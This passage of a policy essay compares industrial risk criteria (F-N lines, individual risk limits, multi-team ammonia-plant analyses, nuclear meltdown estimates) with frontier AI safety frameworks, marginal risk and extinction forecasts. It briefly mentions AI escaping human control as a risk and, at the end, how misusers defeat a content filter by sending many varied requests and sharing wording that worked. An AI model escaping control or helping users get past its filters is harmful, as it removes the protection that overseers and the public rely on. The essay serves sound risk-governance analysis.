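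Evans and Verlander propose minimizing expected disutility, or average harm. The regulator decides how bad an accident with N deaths is, multiplies that harm by the accident's frequency, and adds up the results for all values of N. If the harm is N itself, the total is the expected number of deaths per year. A regulator who thinks one large accident is worse than several small ones with the same total deaths can use a function that rises faster than N. The totals for separate plants can be added together, so two plants that are each at their limit are together exactly at the combined limit.

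This method requires the regulator to state openly how much worse a disaster is than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. With a slope of −2, that judgement is only implicit in the steepness of the line. Stating it openly may make the method harder to adopt, since officials would have to defend a particular weight in public. The regulator would still need the F-N curve to see how large the accidents could be.

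Defenders of criterion lines can reply that regulators rarely use them as the final test. HSE told its inspectors to treat calculated societal risks as rough indications, and American dam agencies use their line to decide which dams need further study. If a line only prompts closer scrutiny, the inconsistency matters less. Inspectors who look closely at plant A may find its risk reasonable and let the plant keep operating.

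The reply works less well for plant B, which would pass the screening test although it causes more deaths than plant A. Overlooking a serious problem is the most damaging error a screening test can make. The regulator could avoid this by checking expected deaths as well, which takes almost no extra work because the analyst already has the frequencies. The reply also fails where the line is binding. Rheinberger and Treich describe regulators who first discard every option that breaches the line and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Under this procedure, a plant like A would be discarded before anyone could point out that it was safer than B.

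### Fairness to individuals and the size of the toll

Limits on individual and societal risk have different moral justifications. Someone who lives beside a plant can object to facing a much higher risk than other people for those people's benefit. An individual limit protects against this unfairness. The objection does not depend on how many others might die, so it gives no reason to treat large accidents as worse. A societal limit has to be justified by the total harm or by what happens to a community when many people die together.

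Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the difference with an example from the economist Peter Diamond. Suppose a coin toss decides what happens to two people, Ann and Bob.

| Case | Heads | Tails | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Most deaths at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| One or the other | Bob dies | Ann dies | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Bob always loses | Bob dies | Bob dies | 0% | 100% | 1 |

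The expected number of deaths is one in every case, so a regulator who looked only at totals would treat the cases alike. A 50% limit on each person's risk of death would rule out the third case, and a ban on double deaths would rule out the first.

In this example, the second case satisfies both limits. But when people's risks are independent, fairness conflicts with avoiding large death tolls, because sharing the same total risk more equally makes many deaths at once more likely. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed this in 1980. If Ann and Bob each have a 10% risk of dying, the chance that both die is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If Ann's risk is 5% and Bob's is 15%, the expected number of deaths is the same, but the chance that both die falls to 0.75%. If Bob bears the whole 20%, that chance falls to zero.

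People seem to care more about sharing a risk fairly than about avoiding many deaths at once. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. Both choices meant ten expected deaths. All but one participant chose the equal division, although it made a very high toll slightly more likely. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against aversion to large accidents, but the participants may simply have refused to favour half of the islanders.

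### Adler's criticism of individual risk

An individual limit does not depend on how many people an activity endangers. Adler (2005), in *Against "individual risk"*, criticizes American agencies for basing so many decisions on the risk to the most exposed person, often without instruction from Congress. Adler compares three hazards that each give everyone exposed a one-in-a-million risk of death. A waste dump affects 10,000 people, a chemical used in factories affects one million workers, and a contaminant in drinking water affects 100 million people. The expected deaths are 0.01, 1 and 100, yet a test based on individual risk treats all three alike.

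Such a test can also put the smaller problem first. If ten people near another dump each had a 1 in 10,000 risk, the expected number of deaths would be only 0.001. An agency with a limit of one in a million would have to act on that dump but not on the drinking water.

The best reply is that an individual limit sets a minimum standard of fairness and was never meant to measure total harm. A test based only on totals would overlook high risks to a few people. Ten people who each face a risk of 1 in 1,000 have, as a group, the same 0.01 expected deaths as the 10,000 people near Adler's first dump, but they have a much stronger complaint. An agency can protect them with an individual limit and use a second test for the total. Adler's criticism therefore applies mainly to agencies that use individual risk alone. By Adler's account, federal programmes that deal with accidents rather than toxic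 substances generally look at the risk to the whole population.

The second test cannot be an F-N line, however, because it would miss the danger in the drinking water, where the 100 victims would die one at a time, in different places and perhaps years apart. Calculating expected deaths would reveal the danger, and so would comparing costs and benefits. At HSE's 2008 value of about £1.65 million per death prevented, removing the contaminant from the water would be worth £165 million, and cleaning up the first dump would be worth £16,500.

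## Whether risks this small can be estimated

A regulator can apply a limit of one in a million only as reliably as analysts can estimate the risk. Nobody can observe a risk that small at a single plant, so analysts have to calculate it. Doubts about such calculations are one argument for Germany's practice of planning without accident frequencies. European researchers have twice tested how far analysts' results differ by giving several teams the same plant to analyse.

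### Several teams, one plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the first exercise between 1988 and 1990. According to its *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988), people were already using probabilistic methods to license plants, but nobody had systematically studied how uncertain the results were. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that 11 teams took part and that their results differed very widely. The organizers could not trace the causes of these differences in enough detail, which led to a second exercise, called ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001.

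*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the second exercise. Seven teams, including HSE and the Dutch research organization TNO, analysed a real ammonia store with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurized tanks for 100 tonnes each, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. The teams visited the site once and received the same documents. The organizers invented the plant's surroundings to hide its identity, and placed more people nearby than lived there.

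Each team did its own full analysis and also assessed 11 specified accidents. The table shows the lowest and highest results for five of them. The distances show how far from the accident the air would still contain enough ammonia, in unfavourable weather, to kill about 1% of people within half an hour.

| Accident | Frequency per year | Highest ÷ lowest | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch refrigerated pipe | 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 80 to 3,466 m |
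| Rupture of a pressurized tank | 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 | 570 to 3,800 m |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 248 | 65 to 10,000 m |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻³ | 615 | 118 to 2,300 m |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 | 200 to 680 m |

These frequencies come from a second round, after the teams had agreed on basic facts about the plant. In the first round, the estimates for the 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of 20,000. The teams had assumed pipe lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and some had not allowed for the time when the pipe was not in use. Once everyone assumed 10 metres and 8,000 hours of use per year, the factor fell to 6. But for the rupture of a truck's tank, the factor grew from about 150 in the first round to more than 3,000 in the second.

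The disagreement about the truck unloading arm had a different cause. One team considered four ways the connection could fail, including a truck moving off too early and a worker connecting the arm badly. It found general failure data for only one of them, the mechanical rupture of the arm, and had to guess the other three. Those guesses dominated its estimate, which Lauridsen and colleagues call exceptionally pessimistic. The other estimates differ by a factor of 40. The outlier was not necessarily the worst estimate, since trucks do sometimes move off too early. An analyst who counts only the causes with good data will get a more precise figure, but it may be too low.

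The teams also disagreed about what would happen after an accident. When liquid ammonia spills onto water, some of it dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof.

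### What the spread means for a limit

Five teams produced maps of location-based risk that could be compared. The 10⁻⁶ contour enclosed the same area as a circle with a radius of 820 metres in one analysis and 1,676 metres in another. Under the Dutch limit, the first result would keep new homes off about 2 square kilometres of land and the second off almost 9. For the 10⁻⁵ contour, the equivalent radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

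If the contours were perfect circles, one team would have put the risk at a house 1,000 metres away below 10⁻⁶, and another would have put it above 10⁻⁵. A Dutch municipality could have allowed more houses there under the first estimate, whereas under the second the authorities would have had three years to reduce the risk to the existing houses.

The results for societal risk differed even more. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, the most pessimistic team estimated 2,000 deaths, and the others estimated between 20 and 200. The Dutch line permits ten deaths at that frequency, so the plant exceeded it in every analysis. The British line permits 1,000, so at that frequency the plant would exceed it only in the most pessimistic analysis.

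The six teams that calculated frequencies did largely agree on which accidents were most and least likely. All six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident, and put the same rupture among the most likely. It had counted the safeguards without considering how reliable each one was. Quantitative risk analysis therefore seems better at showing which part of a plant to improve first than whether the plant meets a limit.

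A single team is also a poor judge of its own accuracy. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the teams' estimates differed by much more than the margin of error each team stated.

### What experience can prove

Even a long record without accidents provides little information about very small risks. Suppose accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of r per plant-year. The chance of seeing none in n plant-years is e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n plant-years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on r is therefore about 3/n. A company that has run ten plants for 30 years without an accident has shown only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100 per plant-year.

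To demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁶ by experience alone, an industry would need about three million plant-years without an accident. Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites would take more than 2,000 years to accumulate them, and the plants would have to stay the same throughout.

Analysts avoid this problem by breaking an accident down into events frequent enough to observe. If a safety valve works 3,000 times in a row, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. If two such valves protect a tank and fail independently, both will fail in at most one in a million demands. But testing each valve separately would not show whether some failures have a cause that disables both, such as a manufacturing fault. If 1 in 100 valve failures has such a cause, these shared failures alone could occur once in 100,000 demands, ten times as often as the bound for independent failures.

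Nuclear power is one of the few industries where a calculated accident frequency can be compared with what happened. The Reactor Safety Study, which a team led by Norman Rasmussen completed for the NRC in 1975, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one meltdown. Five reactors had meltdowns in the three best-known accidents alone: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

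How badly the estimate failed depends on whether Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled all three reactors, counts as one accident or three, which makes the total three or five. If the true average were one accident in this period, the chance of three or more would be about 8%, and the chance of five or more about 0.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen's team, which had studied two American reactors and not the Soviet design used at Chernobyl. American reactors have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which is consistent with the estimate, since it implies a 22% chance of at least one in that time.

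The study thus probably underestimated the risk from the world's reactors, but by a factor of a few rather than thousands. However, this tests only a frequency of 1 in 20,000. Estimates for the much rarer accidents that would kill many people nearby remain almost untested.

### How regulators manage the uncertainty

HSE conceded in 1992 that nobody should take a calculated risk of one in a million literally. It was even more cautious about software. It thought that nobody could then support a claim better than about 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a software-based safety system. If a plant needed such a system once a year, the software alone could cause 10⁻⁴ failures per year. To reach 10⁻⁶, the operator would need a second system that failed at most once in 100 demands and did not share the first one's faults.

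Rules about design therefore supplement the numbers. A spare pump of the same design protects against a random breakdown but not against a design fault, because both pumps would have the fault. HSE called the remedy "design diversity", which means using backups that different people designed independently. This works well for simple devices but less well for software. In experiments, programmers working separately on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. HSE also wanted analysts to choose cautious figures, and it considered engineers' judgement indispensable because any calculation might leave out something that could go wrong.

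Cautious figures make it less likely that a dangerous plant will pass, but they make the result harder to interpret. If an analyst multiplies three factors and sets each three times too high, the calculated risk is 27 times too high. A plant whose calculated risk is ten times the limit may then be safe enough, and two plants with the same calculated risk may not be equally dangerous.

The Dutch solution is to standardize the calculation. RIVM's *Benchmark risk analysis models* compared five sets of tools on an imaginary Dutch plant, and the results mostly fell within a factor of ten of one another. The participants were supposed to follow the official guidelines, but all deviated somewhere, because of their software, for convenience or on principle. RIVM thought further improvement would be difficult unless the law made the guidelines compulsory. The Netherlands now prescribes both the software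 and the manual for each type of activity, as RIVM's *risk calculation methods* explains.

A prescribed method treats similar plants alike, which matters a great deal when regulators use a risk contour to decide who may build a house, but it does not make the estimate correct. If the standard failure rate for a tank is ten times too low, every Dutch analyst will make the same error, and comparing their results will not reveal it. Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble (2011), in *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches*, found that the British, French, Walloon and Dutch methods gave similar results for an imaginary LPG plant, although they worked very differently. Their agreement is somewhat better evidence that the estimates are correct, but the four methods could still share a mistake.

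Field experiments can test part of the calculation. According to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*, 21 groups modelled ammonia releases between 2021 and 2024 that researchers had carried out and measured in the 1980s and 1990s. In slides on the exercise, HSE (2022) reported that some predictions from one class of models matched the measurements well, but that outliers widened the range of predicted concentrations to between one and two orders of magnitude. Most of these models also tended to predict too little gas at long distances in some trials, an error that would make the contour around a real plant too small.

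### Building a risk model for AI

People who estimate the risks of AI have borrowed many of these methods. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which the analyst first builds scenarios that trace each step from a source of danger, such as a model's ability to write malicious code, to the eventual harm, and then estimates the likelihood and severity of each step.

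Most public work on AI risk had not gone that far by the end of 2025. Developers mainly measured what their models could do. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as one input to a risk estimate, because harm also depends on who would misuse the model, which targets they would choose and how well those targets could defend themselves. Reporting only capability is like reporting how much ammonia a chemical plant's tank holds, but not how often tanks burst or who lives nearby.

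In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one of the most detailed attempts, Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. For some estimates they used a Delphi study, in which experts give figures separately, see the group's answers and reasoning, and then revise their own. They also had language models play the part of experts. The experts and the language models both had to estimate what a given score on a hacking test would mean for real attacks. The researchers then used a computer to draw thousands of combinations of values from the estimated ranges, which produced a distribution of possible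 harm.

A hypothetical example shows how such a model works. If 100 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed and each successful attack causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups, the number of attempts per group and the success rate each by 50%, the expected damage rises to about $34 million a year.

Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the resulting estimate is typically uncertain by a factor of about 9 in either direction. If the errors all go in the same direction, for example because the experts all overrate the same AI model, the estimate could be off by a factor of 81. Touzet and colleagues criticize much of the existing work on AI for neglecting such dependencies.

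Estimates for the most extreme outcomes are much less structured. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The medians differ by a factor of about eight, and individual answers differed far more. The two groups had access to each other's arguments, so missing information alone does not explain the disagreement.

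### Whether such estimates can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable for policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of millions of similar drivers, but AI has no comparable set of past cases. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion, but no such theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which they consider too weak a basis for burdensome restrictions. They prefer policies that would help with a wide range of possible risks.

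A good forecasting record does not show that someone can estimate risks this small, because it mostly concerns more likely events. The 3/n rule applies to forecasters too. If a forecaster gives 1,000 unrelated events a chance of 1 in 1,000 each and none of them happens, that shows only that the average chance was probably below 3 in 1,000. Nobody has a comparable record on events that could end civilization.

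Supporters of quantitative estimates can reply that nuclear regulators also began with poor data. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the probabilities in Rasmussen's study were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a small leak and mistakes by the operators led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk when regulators were concentrating on the rupture of large pipes. Its method later became standard in the industry.

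This history is a good reason to build models of AI risk before the data are good, but a weaker reason to trust the resulting probabilities, since Rasmussen's study proved most useful for showing where the danger lay. Nuclear engineers also had advantages that AI researchers lack. They had designed the reactor, knew what each part was for, and had failure records for similar pumps and valves from other industries. AI developers train their models rather than assembling them from parts they understand, and Touzet and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can establish how a model will behave elsewhere. Reactors also change little over decades, whereas developers replace AI models within months and attackers adapt to defences.

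Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for extinction and weaker for cyberattacks. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so an analyst who predicts how much AI will increase successful attacks can compare the prediction with the next year's losses. Separating the effect of AI from other changes will be hard, but repeated errors should become visible. Yearly losses would not correct an estimate that AI has a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing thousands of people, even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

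## Applying industrial risk limits to frontier AI

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before the company must add safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability of such an attack and the number of people it could kill, much as rules for chemical plants do for accidents.

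At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk or other factors. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made the first detailed case that estimated risk should help define them. They observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and gave little attention to how likely one was.

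### What companies and governments require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the companies stated its maximum acceptable risk as both a probability and a severity. Some gave only a severity. xAI's figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm started at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On an F-N graph, these figures would give a value for N but not for F. OpenAI's definition doesn't show whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such harm or only a 1 in a billion chance.

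SaferAI, which produced the study, also wrote the benchmark the study used and helped write the policy of G42, the company that ranked third. But anyone can check in the published policies that the probabilities are missing.

Anthropic has since moved further from a fixed limit on risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a plan for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

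The version in force since July 2026 recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It gives no figure for "significantly", although it does for some capability thresholds, such as a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to the automation of research. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Swiss authorities weigh similar considerations when a chemical plant's risk falls between their two lines, but Anthropic makes the judgement itself.

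In the European Union, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and submitting its safety policy to the EU's AI Office. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code requires companies to apply criteria for acceptable risk. These must include a safety margin in case tests miss a capability, the model improves later or safeguards fail. But companies may express their estimates in words, such as an "unlikely" probability and a "high" impact. The AI Act does set a numerical threshold for the computing used to train a model, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly for choosing which models to examine.

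California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company that has promised no numerical limit cannot violate one, so the threat of a fine may discourage precise promises. Two more laws, signed in September 2026, regulate who may audit AI companies. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they do not require any company to have an audit.

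In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: controls within each company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These layers determine who checks the safeguards, but not how much risk may remain. The companies are to develop common standards among themselves. On 3 December 2026, they agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The published milestones do not include a numerical limit on risk.

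### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

In most industries, operators compare the estimated risk of an activity directly with a limit. Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits in AI mainly to decide where capability thresholds should lie, because evaluators can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. A company would choose a limit on risk, model how a capability could lead to harm, and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

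Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 10⁻⁴ per year to the chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. It estimates that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. If the model raises that chance to 2 in 100,000, it adds 20 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, twice the limit. The company could release the model only with safeguards that stop at least half the groups from getting its help. If a later model raised each group's chance to 11 in 100,000, it would add 2 × 10⁻³ per year, and the safeguards would have to stop 95% of the groups.

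Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that fixing any two of capability, safeguards and tolerated risk determines the third. Companies that publish only capability thresholds and safeguards have therefore chosen a level of risk without stating it. In the example, an outsider who knew only that the safeguards stopped 95% of the groups could not tell whether the company was being strict.

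A stated limit would also let a company compare dangers. Without one, it might accept a much higher risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. A company that sets its limit before it estimates the risk will also find it harder to declare whatever result it gets acceptable.

The company in the example could still adjust its estimate. If it lowered the estimated number of groups from 20 to 10, the first model would meet the limit without any safeguards. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological agent or releasing it. This makes manipulation harder, although someone still has to choose the steps and combine the estimates.

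Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think a risk limit should inform decisions but not determine them. If the estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. HSE gave its own figures a similar role, but many British firms came to treat them as targets. An AI company under commercial pressure might do the same and stop improving its safeguards once its estimate fell below the limit.

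### Whether to borrow the industrial figures

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerated risk through a democratic process. Until regulators do, companies should set it themselves after consulting the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. An AI company that wants to impose more risk than aircraft makers and reactor operators do should have to make the case for it, just as they have to show that their aircraft and reactors are safe enough.

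The proposal is harder to apply because those industries have no common norm. A company that adopted the British line could truthfully say it followed industrial practice while imposing 10,000 times the risk that the Dutch line allows for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths.

Campos and colleagues give an example of a risk tolerance: a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This is 500 times the maximum frequency HSE tolerates for an accident that kills 50 or more people. But damage to infrastructure may not kill anyone, so industrial limits on deaths do not show whether 10% is too high. Before companies can justify departing from an industrial limit, someone has to specify which industry's limit it is and which kind of harm it covers.

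Others doubt that the comparison is useful. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together AI developers and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in 2025. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarizes part of the discussion under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants noted that frontier AI keeps changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that general-purpose systems have too many uses for anyone to foresee all the harms.

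Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. Waiting for a long record also carries risks. Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that several industries adopted safety limits only after accidents harmed the public. The United States, for instance, introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several major dams failed.

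The reply deals with AI's novelty better than with its generality. A reactor has one main purpose and can release radioactivity in a limited number of ways, so analysts can list the important accidents and add up their frequencies. For a general-purpose model, the total covers only the scenarios that someone thought of. A regulator could limit one kind of harm at a time, such as deaths from biological attacks, but each limit would have to be stricter than a single limit on all harms combined. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. These were later replaced with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the sum of the three.

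Companies could also derive a limit from the benefits of AI instead of borrowing one from another industry. Maritime regulators have used a similar method. They calculated airline revenue per death in aviation, as a measure of economic benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need some form of cost-benefit analysis because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. But they warn that measuring benefits by revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

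### A limit for eight billion people

A limit on individual risk designed for the neighbours of a factory gives strange results when the whole world is at risk. If each of 8 billion people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, the expected number of deaths is 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or 8,000 per year. The deaths could occur one at a time, but a one-in-a-million chance per year that everyone dies would give each person the same risk and would also comply with the limit.

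The table shows what several industrial rules would permit if a regulator extended them to human extinction, with N equal to 8 billion.

| Rule | Highest chance of extinction per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| British ceiling for members of the public | 10⁻⁴ | 800,000 |
| Dutch limit for homes | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| British line for sites, 10⁻²/N | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Dutch line for plants, 10⁻³/N² | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
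| Hong Kong and Flanders, no accident with more than 1,000 deaths | 0 | 0 |

Neither the British nor the Dutch line was designed for this purpose, and applying them here extends both far beyond the accidents they were meant to cover. The result depends heavily on the choice of line, since the frequencies the two permit differ by a factor of 80 billion. Even the more lenient line allows extinction only once in 800 billion years on average, almost 60 times the age of the universe.

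The British line is much stricter than the limit of 10⁻⁶ because it gives AI the same allowance as a single chemical site, which is 0.01 expected deaths per year from accidents of any one size. That is an annual risk of one in a million each when shared among 10,000 neighbours, but about one in a trillion when shared among 8 billion people. If AI received the combined allowance of Britain's 1,400 or so major hazard sites, the permitted chance of extinction would rise to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ per year. A limit of 10⁻⁶ would require the allowance of 800,000 sites. A regulator would first have to decide how large a share of the world's industrial danger AI may account for, which the F-N line does not specify.

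Some people treat the industrial figures only as an upper bound. They argue that if a regulator will not let a factory expose one neighbour to a risk of death above one in a million a year, it should be at least as strict with a company that exposes everyone. The limit for extinction should be lower still, because nobody would survive to rebuild and no future generations would be born. This argument avoids the difficulty of extending an F-N line, but it requires a choice between the Dutch limit for homes and the British ceiling. At the British ceiling of 10⁻⁴ per year, the chance of extinction would be about 1% per century.

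Forecasts of extinction from AI are unreliable, but they suggest that this choice matters. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and the median specialist's to about 4 × 10⁻⁴. These exceed one in a million by factors of about 50 and 400. Only the specialists' figure exceeds the British ceiling, while the superforecasters' would fall within HSE's tolerable range.

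One objection is that AI could also save lives. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI improved medicine enough to prevent 1% of those deaths, it would save 600,000 lives a year, 75 times the expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

The objection is a good reason not to hold AI to the limit for a single factory, but a weaker reason to have no ceiling. Industrial ceilings exist to protect people from bearing too much risk for benefits that others consider worthwhile. Many people might gain from AI and still prefer slower progress to risking their children's lives. The comparison also holds only if saving lives depends on taking the risk. If a company could provide the same medicine a few years later with much better safeguards, only the benefits lost to the delay should count in favour of going ahead now.

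### Marginal risk

AI companies often assess marginal risk, which is the danger their model adds, rather than the total danger. Criminals attacked computers long before AI, so it makes little sense to blame a new model for every cyberattack. Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, and total risk where it creates a new one, such as an AI system escaping human control. They would express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

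A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline used to measure it. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% per year without AI and 3% if either or both of two equally capable models are available. Withdrawing one model would not reduce the risk while the other remained, so each company could correctly claim that its own model has a marginal risk of zero. Both models would then pass any limit on marginal risk, even though together they have tripled the chance of an attack.

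Small permitted increases also accumulate. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the risk can be almost seven times as high after 20 releases and more than 100 times as high after 50, even though no single release breaks the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk grows undetected. European transport regulators use a similar principle, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This works when the existing system has a settled safety record, but if companies keep releasing riskier AI models, each becomes part of the baseline for the next.

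Anthropic has adopted some rules for such arguments. When it relies on marginal risk to justify proceeding despite high industry-wide risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. These rules let outsiders examine the reasoning, but they do not cap the total risk from the industry.

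A fixed baseline would prevent the gradual drift. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, where it compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. A limit on the total increase since a fixed year would also cover the two equally capable models in the example, because neither would be part of the other's baseline.

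### Where the comparison with industry fails

A chemical plant mainly endangers the people around it. Regulators can map the risk, keep new homes out of the most dangerous area and count the people who remain. A computer attack or an engineered virus can reach people almost anywhere, so distance offers little protection. A limit on individual risk is very weak when so many people share the risk. A disaster that killed 800,000 people once a century would cause an average of 8,000 deaths a year, an annual risk of one in a million for each of the world's 8 billion people. That would be just within the Dutch limit on individual risk for homes.

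Regulators would also have to decide whether a limit covers a model, a company or the whole industry. As with plants and railways, a limit for each small unit lets the total risk grow with the number of units. If every model could add a risk of 10⁻⁶ per year, 100 models could add 10⁻⁴. A limit for each company would encourage firms to split, and a limit for the industry would require someone to divide it among companies. If 12 companies shared a limit of 10⁻⁶ equally, each would get about 8 × 10⁻⁸, and every new competitor would reduce the others' shares.

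The same difficulty arises within one company when a model poses several kinds of danger. Ziosi and colleagues found that safety policies usually judge each kind separately and rarely explain how to combine them. A model could therefore be just below the limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control without anyone having decided whether its total risk was acceptable.

Most industrial failure frequencies are estimated on the assumption that nobody is looking for the weakest part of the safety system, but people who deliberately misuse AI do look for it. If a filter fails to block 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests at random, someone who sends 10,000 different requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. They can then show others which wording worked, so the failure rate that engineers measured before release may no longer apply a day later. The frequency of attacks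 also depends on how many people want to cause harm, which the company cannot control or easily find out.

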